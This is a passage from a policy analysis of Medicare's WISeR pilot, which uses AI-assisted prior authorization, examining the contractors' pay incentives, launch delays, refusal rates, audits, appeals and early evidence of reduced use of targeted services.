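Critics say that paying for refusals will produce too many of them. Forty-two Democratic lawmakers objected to compensation "based on a share of averted expenditures" in a letter reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CEPR, a progressive think tank, argues that the arrangement encourages companies to deny as much care as possible. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, called it a "structurally biased compensation design".

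Their best argument is that the company has a financial stake in refusing. Honest clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether pain greatly affects someone's life. If a company consistently refuses in such doubtful cases, each decision can still look plausible, and an auditor may accept most of them. The companies could also earn more without telling anyone to refuse, for example by giving reviewers little time to search for missing evidence.

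CMS replies that the rules reward only appropriate refusals. In its FAQ, CMS says the design "disincentivizes" wrong refusals through audits, the cost of resubmissions, the single payment and the loss of payment after a successful appeal. Mehmet Oz, who leads the agency, told NewsNation that the purpose was to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, not to deny care.

There are other good arguments for the arrangement. Original Medicare pays providers more when they give more treatment, even when it is unnecessary, and paying a company to look for unnecessary treatment creates some pressure in the other direction. Medicare also takes less financial risk, because a company that builds expensive software and finds little waste bears most of the loss. CMS said it wanted to test this approach as an alternative to buying review services in the usual way.

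The companies do not always maximize their short-term income. EFF reported that, before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Those approvals would have earned it nothing. Virtix Health also gave up possible income from refusing requests when it chose a lower threshold for exempting doctors, though it saves the cost of reviewing many requests that it would approve anyway.

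CEPR's claim is too strong, because refusing everything would bring expensive resubmissions and probably get a company removed. CMS also overstates its case when it suggests that the safeguards make wrong refusals unprofitable. A company can earn a lot by wrongly refusing an expensive implant if nobody challenges the decision, and the expected penalty is small unless CMS audits often and carefully.

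The formula also rewards refusals rather than reductions in waste. If a company taught doctors the rules so well that they stopped requesting unnecessary procedures, Medicare would save money but the company would earn nothing for the avoided requests. CMS requires the companies to educate doctors, but the formula gives them little reason to do it well.

### How Medicare pays other reviewers

Hanson notes that Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. These contractors may still make mistakes or work slowly, and they have less financial reason to find savings, but they do not gain $4,171 by denying a stimulator in a doubtful case.

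A closer precedent is Medicare's use of Recovery Audit Contractors, companies that look for incorrect payments on claims Medicare has already paid and keep a percentage of the money they recover. *Is WISeR Wise?*, an analysis by the accounting and consulting firm PYA, says the WISeR arrangement resembles the pay of these "bounty hunters". But recovery auditors can also earn a fee for finding that Medicare paid too little, whereas WISeR companies earn nothing for finding that a patient qualifies. Recovery auditors also review claims after treatment, so their mistakes mainly affect doctors and hospitals.

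In one respect, private Medicare Advantage insurers have a stronger reason to refuse care than the WISeR companies do. They receive a fixed amount for each member, so they keep all the money they save by refusing a treatment, while a WISeR company gets a quarter of it. But if the patient gets worse and needs surgery, the insurer usually has to pay for it. A WISeR company does not, and it could earn another payment by refusing a later request for a different procedure on the pilot's list.

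CMS could have paid the companies a flat fee for each review, with a bonus for accurate decisions. That would remove the direct reward for refusing, but Medicare would have to pay for reviews even if they saved nothing. The pilot will not show clearly which approach works better, because all six companies receive the same 25% rate and the new payment method began at the same time as the new companies and their software. If refusal rates are higher than under Medicare's regular contractors, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the pay.

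## Why did decisions take weeks when they were due in days?

A review company has three days to answer a standard request. In the first months of 2026 many doctors waited weeks, and by the end of March CMS had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters and other failures. Most of the early delay seems to have come from receiving requests, issuing tracking numbers and sending out decisions, not from judging whether patients qualified. CMS began the pilot before all the companies had working systems, and Ohio's company had warned CMS about this a month earlier.

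### Ohio's unfinished software

CMS named Innovaccer as Ohio's review company on November 6, 2025, 60 days before doctors could send in their first requests. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would have to start with software that lacked some functions and was not fully tested. According to EFF, which obtained the records by suing CMS, the company said that requirements kept changing and that the project's governance process was unclear. It also had no time to test the whole system with doctors and hospitals.

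Doctors faced the same problem. When one asked in December how to test the process, CGS, Ohio's Medicare contractor, replied that CMS had not provided a testing period. CMS then published a new version of its guide for doctors on December 23, 13 days before requests opened.

CMS kept to its start date. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and told the agency that "auto-affirming is the only path available". This was probably the safest choice for patients, because it kept untested software from contributing to wrong refusals. But it suspended the check that the pilot was supposed to test. Ohio doctors still had to collect records and file requests, even though the company planned to approve them all. It is unclear when the automatic approvals ended. While they lasted, Ohio's approval rate did not measure how many requests met Medicare's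 rules.

Automatic approval should have made Ohio the fastest of the six states, but doctors still had to receive the approval, and the claim also needed a tracking number. Innovaccer was supposed to open a website on January 5 where doctors could file requests and follow their progress. It missed that date, so requests had to go through CGS by fax or mail, or through Medicare's electronic system for exchanging records. Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model*, a web page for Ohio doctors, describes the route for a faxed or mailed request. CGS forwarded it to Innovaccer, which then had to send its decision to CGS, the doctor and the patient, and the request could be delayed at each step.

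CMS gave Innovaccer until February 5 to open the website. The site "was still not operational by that date", according to a performance notice that CMS sent the company on February 20 and that Hanson quotes in Newsweek. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments if Innovaccer missed the plan's deadlines. Innovaccer earned nothing from automatic approvals, so CMS may have had little money to withhold for the first quarter, and the threat may have put little pressure on the company at first.

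In March, Ohio practices described the effects of the delays in feedback forms about Innovaccer. One practice wrote that patients were calling in tears because their pain procedures were on hold. It said that waiting three or four days was already hard for vulnerable patients, but weeks without an answer were unacceptable. Another respondent reported seeing three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about vertebral augmentation.

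A third respondent had waited more than a month and a half for tracking numbers and had to cancel surgeries. To have waited that long by the end of March, the respondent must have filed by mid-February, when Innovaccer may still have been approving every request. If so, a decision that required no medical judgment took more than six weeks to become usable.

These responses help to show where the process failed, but they cannot show how many Ohio patients had to wait, because people with complaints are more likely to fill in feedback forms. Other records support the responses. A status report of April 6, 13 weeks after the first requests, described features that Innovaccer had still not finished building or testing. In May, CGS (2026) was still explaining how to get a single tracking number for several related services and how to send records through its own website.

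In August, Innovaccer gave doctors its own account in slides published by the Ohio State Medical Association. It said it had "started two months later" than the other companies, although the same slides give its launch date as January 5. It may have been counting from when its website opened or when genuine reviews began. During the first half of the year, it opened the website, set up a call center and added medical reviewers, all of which a company would ideally do before taking its first request.

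### New Jersey and Arizona

In New Jersey and Arizona, the problem was notifying doctors and patients of the companies' decisions. CMS's letters to the companies are among the more than 800 pages of records that EFF released on October 27, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the company handling requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, so they dated from about January 14, little more than a week after the pilot began accepting requests. Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes.

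CMS wrote to Zyter on February 27 after learning that the company had not sent a single decision letter to doctors or patients in Arizona. By then, Arizona doctors had been able to file requests for more than seven weeks. CMS also questioned whether Zyter had adequate processes for handling their complaints.

Zyter answered that it had joined the pilot about a month after the other companies and had little time to prepare. It said the problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". That may be true, but a doctor waiting to schedule an injection still needed the decision, and CMS's time limit runs until the company communicates it. Zyter said it was meeting the deadlines as of February 28, the day after CMS's letter.

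Some Arizona doctors then had trouble getting paid. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes a billing mismatch that led Medicare to deny payment to doctors who had Zyter's authorization. At a webinar in April, a Zyter executive acknowledged a large payment backlog going back to January. Jerry Sobel, a pain doctor near Phoenix, told KFF Health News that Medicare had not paid him for nine epidural injections as of May.

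CMS's fourth letter went to Virtix Health in Washington on March 17. It raised complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and the company's pattern of refusals.

None of the released letters went to Cohere Health in Texas or Humata Health in Oklahoma. This may mean that those companies performed better, but doctors in both states complained too. In March, WP Intelligence, a Washington Post research service, found delays in all six states, according to *New report*, a summary by RISE, an association for people who work in health insurance.

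### How many decisions were late?

The best evidence comes from status reports that Medicare's regional contractors sent to CMS. These contractors handled the requests and claims alongside the review companies and could see when decisions came back. They had some stake in the matter, because some delays arose in exchanges with their own systems, but they had less reason to exaggerate than an angry doctor or a senator opposed to the pilot.

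EFF reports that the companies missed the three-day limit for "a significant number of requests" in the first few months, and it published January figures for two of the companies. One status report mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Requests opened on January 5, so the wait could not have reached 83 days before March 29, and the doctor had been waiting nearly as long as the pilot had been running. A delay that long probably means that someone lost or misrouted the request. This case doesn't show how long the typical wait was, but it suggests that nobody had a reliable way to find missing requests.

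Official timeliness figures may also understate the wait for doctors and patients, because the three days exclude the time a request first spends with the Medicare contractor and any later wait for a tracking number. If the company dismisses a request over a clerical error, the doctor has to file again and a new three-day period begins. A patient could therefore wait two or three weeks even if the company met every deadline.

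### The Washington hospital survey

The most widely quoted figures come from an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The office of Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from the state, published the results in a *Snapshot Report*. The hospitals said that what used to take about two weeks now took four to eight.

The report is inconsistent about what took four to eight weeks. According to its text, it was approval, and Newsweek repeated this. But its table gives the same figures as the time to complete a procedure, as does the senator's press release, *In Letter to RFK Jr., Cantwell Demands Changes*. This reading makes more sense, because Original Medicare did not require approval for most of these procedures before 2026, so there was no earlier two-week approval time to compare with.

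It also fits the report's other main figure. The University of Washington's medical system said on April 20 that Virtix Health was taking an average of 15 to 20 days to respond to urgent and standard requests alike. The table below shows how such a delay would affect a procedure that used to take two weeks to arrange, assuming the hospital starts arranging it only after approval and resubmits a refused request the same day.

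| Time the company takes to answer | Total wait if it approves the first request | Total wait if it refuses once, then approves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 17 days | 20 days |
| 15 days | 29 days | 44 days |
| 20 days | 34 days | 54 days |

The last two rows range from about four weeks to nearly eight, close to what the hospitals reported. The first row shows that if the company met its deadline, the pilot would still add several days to a patient's wait, but not several weeks.

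The university's own comparison is less useful because its approval times from before the pilot, one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones, look like targets rather than measurements from 2025. They match the deadlines that Cantwell's report attributes to CMS.

The survey has other weaknesses. The sixteen hospitals are a small group with a financial interest in the pilot, which can delay or deny their payments. The report does not explain how they measured the waits or compare them with waits at hospitals outside the pilot. A senator who opposes WISeR chose what to publish. But CMS has separately found that Virtix missed its deadlines, so waits in Washington probably did grow substantially, though the exact size of the increase is much less certain.

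Some complaints were about Virtix's website, which showed updates on a request only to the employee who had filed it. If that person was on vacation, nobody else in the office could check whether the company had answered. Hospitals also said they had added staff and hours to handle prior authorization and were scheduling patients by when approvals arrived instead of by medical need.

### What the delays were like for patients

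In April, nearly 100 patients in the University of Washington's system were waiting for epidural steroid injections because of the pilot. In February, a neurosurgeon had recommended an injection for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old Washington man with scoliosis and degenerative joint disease. Virtix refused the request on March 4, then approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application.

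Judging by these dates, Edgerly waited at least 23 days for the first answer and another 26 for the second. A faster company would have spared him most of the delay, even if it had made the same mistake or his doctor had left out the same document. During those weeks he could not drive or leave the house, and he canceled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He could walk again after the injection.

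Edgerly also tried to pay for the injection himself, but could not while his doctor was challenging the refusal. Medicare's rules allow a doctor to go ahead after a refusal if the patient has received written notice of the likely cost. The clinic may have been cautious, or it may not have understood the new rules. Either way, uncertainty about the pilot may have kept him in pain longer than the pilot required.

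In Oklahoma, Bill Curry, the cattle farmer who has regular spinal injections, learned that he needed approval only after driving to his clinic in February. He returned about a month later for the injection, and the two trips took 10 hours of driving in total. His clinic apparently did not have an approval when he first arrived, so the review company may not have caused most of the delay. With more notice, he could have waited at home for the approval. Curry said he might go to Kansas, where the pilot does not apply, for future injections.

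Other delays came after treatment. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said that Medicare is supposed to pay a claim with no problems within 15 days, but that he was seeing delays of six to eight weeks. Slow payment can seriously strain a small practice that has already paid for staff and supplies, and it might make a doctor less willing to offer the procedure.

These accounts show how a delay can harm someone, but not how often that happened. Reporters and senators look for patients with a story to tell, and patients who were approved within an hour are unlikely to contact them. CMS's letters, as Hanson points out, do not establish that the companies' problems caused anyone to lose necessary care. Andrew Jones, who runs the Washington health system Confluence Health, worried that patients stuck waiting would turn to addictive painkillers. That is plausible, especially since epidural injections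 are one alternative to opioids, but it is only a prediction.

### Was the start too fast?

The rushed launch explains much of the delay. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it. Todd Baker, who led the Ohio State Medical Association until recently, said this was "quicker than normal" for the federal government. Jeremy Friese, the head of Humata, also called the rollout "aggressive", though Humata is one of the two companies with no warning letter in the released records. Abe Sutton of CMS's Innovation Center did not comment on the schedule when KFF Health News asked.

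Innovaccer's warning matters most here because the company gave it in December, before anything had gone wrong. It had no missed deadlines to blame on the timetable, and it admitted that its product was not ready even though it stood to gain from a smooth launch. CMS could have postponed the start in Ohio alone, or let doctors there bill as usual until the website worked, but it required them to use the system anyway.

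The companies also seem to have misjudged how many cases they would get. Innovaccer said in August that it was getting substantially more than it had projected. It could have roughly estimated the number of procedures from past Medicare claims, but not how many doctors would send duplicates, resubmit refused requests or ask about services outside the pilot. It might have learned that from a short trial with a few clinics.

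The fast start probably doesn't fully explain the delays, because delays it caused should have faded by spring. The University of Washington was still reporting waits of 15 to 20 days on April 20, 15 weeks after the first requests.

### Too many handovers

Connecting new companies to Medicare's existing claims system also caused delays. In the older prior authorization program for hospital outpatient care, the Medicare contractor reviews the request and later processes the claim. WISeR splits this work between the contractor and the review company, which have to pass requests, decisions and tracking numbers back and forth.

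Many of the early failures occurred at these handovers between organizations' systems. They left the Ohio practice waiting for tracking numbers and the Arizona doctors with approvals but no payment. In August, Innovaccer told Ohio doctors that one lesson it had learned since the launch was that reviewing claims after treatment depends on "airtight data exchange", with consistent formats and confirmation that nothing has gone missing.

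These faults are easier to fix than a shortage of doctors to review cases, because engineers only have to correct each mismatch once. But some delay will remain as long as two organizations handle each request.

The AI does not appear to have been the main cause of the delays, a conclusion PYMNTS reached about Ohio and Arizona. Friese said that in Oklahoma the software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the medical records support approval. That figure excludes requests with incomplete records or doubtful evidence, which take longer. Even if the software can read a file in seconds, the doctor still waits when the file spends a week in a fax queue or the decision letter never goes out.

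AI may have contributed indirectly, if companies expected software to clear most requests and hired too few people to handle the rest or answer the phone. Jennifer Valle, an insurance supervisor at a radiology practice in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that reviewers asked for scans that were already in the file, which can add days to the wait. Outsiders can't easily tell whether software or a person overlooked the scans.

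### Is delay built into the design?

Some critics think the pilot would cause harmful delays even if all the technology worked. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026), Yaver and AcademyHealth, an organization for health services researchers, accept that Original Medicare pays for some unnecessary care, but they argue that a broad new approval requirement is the wrong way to reduce it. They argue that older people would find this requirement especially hard to deal with, because they tend to need more care, have less money to pay for it themselves and find insurance documents hard to follow. Rural practices may not have enough staff to follow up on requests.

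They describe a real and lasting burden, but their argument does not explain waits of several weeks. Having to send in records and wait three days is a nuisance for most people and a hardship for some. The Ohio practice that complained in March also distinguished between a delay of a few days and one of several weeks. CMS could remove most of the longer delay without changing the pilot's basic design.

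Cantwell says that CMS financially rewards the companies for "delaying or denying care". The claim about denial is easier to defend than the claim about delay, because a company can profit from a refusal but earns nothing while a request is pending, and late decisions lower its quality score.

The payment rules could still cause delays by giving the companies too little reason to prevent them. The companies earn nothing for approvals, and even the worst quality score cuts a company's pay by only 10%. If a company needs 20 more people to answer on time, answering late may be cheaper. The companies also had to cover their costs through the chaotic first quarter before CMS paid them anything. It is not known whether any company limited hiring for these reasons, and the threat of losing the contract gives each company a reason to answer on time.

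Based on the evidence so far, the rushed start and the faulty handovers account for most of the long waits from January to March. The basic design probably adds several days to a typical case, and more when a request needs a second round. Washington's waits are harder to explain because they were still long in April.

### Did the waits get shorter?

There is little evidence from after April. Genzeon and Zyter had told CMS that they had fixed most of their problems, and Ohio doctors could use Innovaccer's website by the summer. In Washington, Virtix Health announced changes in July to simplify resubmissions and explained how to escalate a stalled request. It also began exempting doctors with good records, which should leave its staff with fewer requests to review. In June, Sutton said that the Arizona payment backlogs "are currently being resolved", but he gave no details.

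All of this makes shorter waits likely, but it doesn't include measured wait times. Innovaccer's August slides, for example, reported the number of cases and the approval rate but not how long decisions took. The slides suggest that many doctors still could not tell what was happening to their requests. The company was getting 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, and 70% were requests for a status update. That is 56 to 70 a day, or roughly one for every ten new cases. Innovaccer said it planned to improve the status information on its website later in the year.

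Innovaccer was also still waiting for medical records in about 15% of cases. The doctor's office, the mail or a company hired to retrieve the records may have caused those delays. Some retrieval companies expected reimbursement for their costs, and Innovaccer had to explain that neither Medicare nor the review companies would pay them.

The clearest sign of continuing trouble is CMS's demand that Virtix submit a corrective plan, about five months after the agency's first letter to the company. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a September 2 alert from the law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS had found that Virtix missed the 72-hour limit both for prior authorization requests and for claims reviewed after treatment. The missed deadlines may date from the spring, so the demand does not prove that Virtix was still late in September, but it does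 show that CMS considered the problem serious.

Other criticism published that month adds little about whether waits had changed. AcademyHealth and Yaver wrote on September 3 that the verdict on the pilot was in, but their evidence on waiting times came from Cantwell's April report, and the other accounts they cited were from March and June. People reading such articles in the fall could easily mistake the wait of 15 to 20 days, which describes one hospital system in April, for the current figure.

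Democratic lawmakers asked CMS on June 22 for comprehensive data on the pilot's performance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). Each company's decision times for the months since do not appear to be public. The most useful figures would be the share of requests each company answers within three days and the number of days from a doctor's first request to a usable tracking number. CMS should already have the first figure, because it uses timeliness to calculate each company's quality score every quarter.

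## How many requests were refused, and were the refusals right?

CMS does not appear to have published refusal rates for the six companies. The available figures suggest Virtix Health refused more than half of the requests it decided in Washington from January to March 2026. The company in Texas refused about a sixth, and the company in Ohio about a fifth. It is much less clear how many of these refusals were wrong, because the results of CMS's audits are not public.

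### The counts so far

The largest count comes from EFF, which reported in September that two companies had refused more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. EFF took these figures from a Medicare contractor's status report dated March 30, 2026. EFF did not name the other company, but it was probably Zyter, because Noridian is the contractor for both Washington and Arizona and would have reported on the two states together.

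A refusal rate of 53% probably comes from the same report. It is apparently the rate for Virtix and does not cover the whole pilot. EFF's summary gives no percentage, but 53%, or about 113 refusals for every 100 approvals, fits its description.

The count of 20,000 is uncertain. In *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, an article for the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., Terzo (2026) used the same release of records but put the two companies' refusals at 5,944. One of the figures may cover a shorter period or leave out repeat refusals.

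KFF's claims data allow a rough check on the figure of 20,000 refusals in Arizona and Washington. About 207,500 people in the six states received a listed service in 2024, or about 52,000 a quarter if each had it once. Texas and Ohio have far more people than Arizona and Washington, so it would be surprising if the 20,000 refusals in the two smaller states were all for different patients. The figure either counts many patients more than once or is too high, so it doesn't show how many people went without treatment.

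| State and company | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix Health | January to March 2026 | More refusals than approvals; probably 53% refused |
| Washington and probably Arizona, combined | January to March 2026 | More than 20,000 refusals (EFF) or 5,944 (Terzo) |
| Texas, Cohere Health | Early 2026 | 62% approved at first, 84% after human review |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | May to August 11, 2026 | About 80% approved |

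The Texas figures come from the Washington Post analysis that AASM cites. The 16% that still lacked approval after human review is a better estimate of the Texas refusal rate than 38%. If the 62% were approvals by software, the other 38% were waiting for a clinician and had not yet been refused.

EFF's summary gives no refusal rate for New Jersey or Oklahoma. Humata's 88% instant approval figure for Oklahoma excludes the requests that Humata is most likely to refuse.

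### A percentage of what?

Innovaccer's refusal rate in Ohio depends on which cases are counted. In the slides published by the Ohio State Medical Association, the company said it had logged 45,000 cases since May, dismissed about 22% of them and was waiting for medical records on about 15%. That leaves 63%, or about 28,000 cases, so the 80% approval rate cannot apply to all the cases and most likely applies only to these. On that reading, Innovaccer approved about 22,700 cases and refused 5,700, which is about 20% of the cases it decided and 13% of those it logged. The 45,000 cases also seem to include both prior authorization requests and claims reviewed after treatment.

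Resubmissions complicate the count further. Suppose doctors send in one request for each of 100 patients, and the company refuses 30. The doctors resubmit 20 of those, and the company approves 15 and refuses five. It also dismisses 30 other requests as duplicates or outside the pilot.

| How someone might calculate the refusal rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions only | 30 of 100 | 30% |
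| All approvals and refusals | 35 of 120 | 29% |
| All requests, including dismissals | 35 of 150 | 23% |
| Patients who never get an approval | 15 of 100 | 15% |

All four are correct, but only the last measures how many patients ended up without an approval. Virtix's figures probably resemble the second, since CMS classifies dismissals separately from refusals and each resubmission gets its own decision, but EFF's summary does not confirm this.

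One patient can account for several refusals, so the number of refusals may be higher than the number of patients refused. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former rock climber in Seattle with a narrowed lower spine. His doctors planned a decompression procedure and an epidural steroid injection. They requested approval for the injection three times, adding records after the first refusal, and were refused each time.

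### CMS's letter to Virtix

On March 17, before the public noticed Virtix's refusals, CMS wrote to the company about multiple complaints from doctors and hospitals. In the letter, which Hanson quotes, CMS cited blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the program's guidance.

Some of Virtix's refusals could be repeats caused by blank refusal letters. A letter is supposed to state which coverage condition the request failed. Without that, a practice has to guess, and may send back the same records and be refused again.

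The released records contain no written reply from Virtix, so its explanation of the pattern is unknown. In late May, the company held a webinar for Washington doctors, and about 185 people signed up. Jeb Shepard, policy director of the Washington State Medical Association, said Virtix did not answer the questions doctors had sent in advance or typed into the chat, which other participants could not see. The company promised to follow up with people individually, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

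CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because it had missed deadlines. According to Parker Poe (2026), CMS's findings concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, presents the order alongside patients' accounts of wrongful refusals, which could suggest that CMS had found the refusals wrong. CMS has apparently never said publicly whether the pattern it questioned in March was a problem.

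Virtix defends its refusals by saying that a physician takes part in each one. It told The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in eastern Washington, that its clinicians also monitor the AI tools' accuracy. It said a request can be refused if it lacks necessary documents, and that the requesting doctor can then resubmit it or discuss the case with one of Virtix's physicians. After his third refusal, Magnuson believed that AI had made the decision, but he may have learned only that the company uses AI.

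Missing documents could account for many refusals in the first months, when Washington doctors were new to the process. But inexperience alone is a weak explanation, because doctors in Texas were just as new to it and the company there eventually approved 84% of requests. Washington also isn't an obvious place to find unusual overuse, since people in Original Medicare there were much less likely in 2024 than those in Arizona to receive one of the listed services. This doesn't prove that Virtix was too strict, because Washington doctors may have sent in worse records or requests for a different mix of procedures.

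By June 1, Virtix had found some doctors with approval rates high enough to exempt them from review. CMS's standard threshold is 90%, but Virtix had used its option to lower it to 80%. Either the refusals were concentrated in particular practices or Virtix had begun approving more requests.

### Are these rates high?

Critics usually compare the pilot with Medicare Advantage, where refusals are much rarer. Its private insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to the site that published Terzo's article, or about 8% of the nearly 53 million requests in KFF's count. EFF uses a matching approval rate of 92% in its lawsuit. The company in Texas refused requests at about twice the private insurers' rate, and Virtix at more than six times that rate.

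But the 8% is an average over a wide range of services, many of them rarely in dispute. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-acute care, such as nursing home care after a hospital stay, at about three times their overall rates. Humana's rate for this care was more than 16 times its overall rate. An insurer's average is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses spinal injections or nerve stimulators. CMS chose the pilot's services partly because it suspected overuse, so we would expect a higher refusal rate even if every reviewer was careful.

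Doctors' experience also affects how many requests are refused. Many have dealt with private insurers' requirements for years and know which records to send. They may also not submit requests they expect to be refused.

Medicare's older program for hospital outpatient services is a closer match to WISeR. It applies Medicare's own coverage rules to a short list of mostly elective procedures. In fiscal year 2023, its reviewers approved 73.9% of requests, so about 26% were not approved. Ohio's 20% and Texas's 16% are below that figure, and only Washington's rate stands out as high. EFF wrote that the documents "appear to support" reports of unusually high refusal rates. That seems fair for Washington, but the Texas and Ohio rates support it only when compared with Medicare Advantage.

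The outpatient program is also an imperfect comparison. It covers different procedures, it had been running for about three years by 2023, and its reviewers did not share in the savings from refusals.

### When is a refusal wrong?

A refusal can be correct under Medicare's rules even though the patient qualifies for the treatment. Suppose the pain specialist in Columbus receives a refusal on the grounds that the patient has not tried simpler treatment.

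| What happened | Did the refusal follow the rules? | Did the patient qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| She had physical therapy, but the practice forgot to send the notes | Yes | Yes |
| The practice sent the notes, but the reviewer missed them | No | Yes |
| She had not tried any simpler treatment, and nothing prevented her from doing so | Yes | No |
| The notes mention therapy but do not make clear whether it failed | A matter of judgment | Unclear |

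Only the second case is plainly the company's mistake, but the patient in the first case loses just as much if nobody sends the notes. She met the conditions for coverage, though the company can fairly say that it had no evidence to approve the request.

Missing paperwork could easily be the most common reason for refusal. When Medicare's regular contractors reviewed ambulance claims before payment in fiscal year 2024, about 84% of the items they denied had no records. The pilot's figures do not separate refusals for missing records from refusals for lack of medical need. CMS could probably separate them, since it gives the companies standard reasons to use in their letters. Even then, a refusal marked "missing imaging" might be the company's error if the scans were already in the file, as in the requests an Oklahoma practice described to KFF Health News.

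Sorting out the paperwork takes time even when the company eventually approves the treatment. Shepard told The Spokesman-Review that practices can spend hours tracking requests and fixing problems, and called the process "an administrative headache".

### What audits could show

An audit is the best test of whether refusals are right. An independent clinician reads the records the company had and decides whether they met the coverage rule. If the clinician also asks the patient's doctor for anything missing, the audit can show how many refused patients qualified.

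CMS already audits the companies. The records EFF lists include a guide to the audits and quality measures, along with contracts for monitoring and evaluating the pilot. CMS has not published how often its auditors disagreed with each company. For the older outpatient program, it reported that auditors and reviewers agreed 99.1% of the time.

The audit could be small. If about 10% of a company's refusals were wrong, a random sample of 200 refusals would normally give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate. The sample would have to include refusals that nobody challenged. CMS would also need to report refusals separately from approvals, because a large number of easy approvals could otherwise hide a poor record on refusals.

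CMS has publicly defended the pilot mainly by pointing to this kind of oversight. In its FAQ, CMS promises to take corrective action to ensure "timeliness, accuracy, and transparency". According to a copy of CMS's answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey, a company with "a high rate of inaccuracy" may lose its place in the pilot, but the copy gives no threshold. In an April 27 statement to The Arizona Republic, Abe Sutton of the Innovation Center said CMS was closely monitoring the pilot and would act if any part of it created "inappropriate barriers to access".

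The letters to four companies show that CMS watches them, but not whether it has found many wrong refusals or few. Democratic lawmakers were pressing the agency for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Parker Poe says that Congress has asked specifically about refusals, appeals and the companies' performance.

### What resubmissions can show

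A company that refuses a request and later approves it may have corrected its own mistake or received the document it needed. The number of reversals alone doesn't show which happened. An approval after the doctor sent nothing new would be much stronger evidence of an error.

The pilot allows unlimited resubmissions, so supporters can reasonably argue that a first refusal is often just a request for better records and that the final decision matters more. Resubmissions may also explain part of the rise in Texas from 62% to 84%.

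A refusal that the company later reverses can still harm a patient in pain. HEALTH CARE un-covered, citing the Seattle Times, describes a Washington patient who said it took more than two months to overturn an incorrect refusal. Magnuson's case is harder to judge. His doctors kept sending more evidence, but the answer stayed the same. The reviewers may have repeated an error, or the injection may not have met Medicare's conditions. Someone would have to compare his records with the rule to find out.

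### Why few appeals would prove little

No appeal results from the pilot appear to be public. Even a very low number of successful appeals would not show that the refusals were right.

In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed about 10% of refusals in 2024 and won about 80% of those appeals. At those rates, insurers reversed about 330,000 of 4.1 million refusals, or 8%. OPB similarly reports that more than 75% of appeals succeed. Appeals alone don't show how many refusals were wrong. The share would be about 8% if every unappealed refusal was correct, and about 80% if the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

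An audit can narrow that range. In 2022, the federal health department's inspector general reported on a sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The years differ, but the result suggests that people who appeal tend to have much stronger cases than those who do not, and that insurers make many more mistakes than appeals correct.

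Appeals would reveal even less under WISeR, because patients can appeal only after treatment, while Medicare Advantage patients can appeal the refusal itself beforehand. If a company wrongly refused 100 nerve stimulators and none of the patients could risk paying for the operation, none of those errors would lead to an appeal.

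## Did patients receive less care, and did they need what they lost?

Researchers have to count treatments to find out whether patients received less care. A count of refusals leaves out patients whose doctors never sent in a request, and it includes patients who got the treatment on a second try. The first study to count treatments found that use of the services covered by the pilot fell in the six states relative to trends elsewhere in the first half of 2026. It could not show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it.

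### The first study

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett, a physician at Brown University, published the study in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records from hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they compared monthly use of the services among Original Medicare patients in the six states with use in all other states and the District of Columbia. The records covered the two years before the pilot and its first six months.

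Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap for injections was 21% from January to March and 9% from April to June. For the other services, it narrowed less, from 21% to 18%.

*Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), from Brown University School of Public Health, describes the declines as significant. Neither university's summary gives confidence intervals, which show how precise the estimates are, so small differences between these percentages may mean little. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supported the research.

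### How the comparison works

Use of a treatment can rise or fall everywhere for reasons unrelated to the pilot, so Neprash and Barnett used the change in other states to estimate what would have happened in the six states without the pilot. Asher and colleagues used a similar method for ambulance rides.

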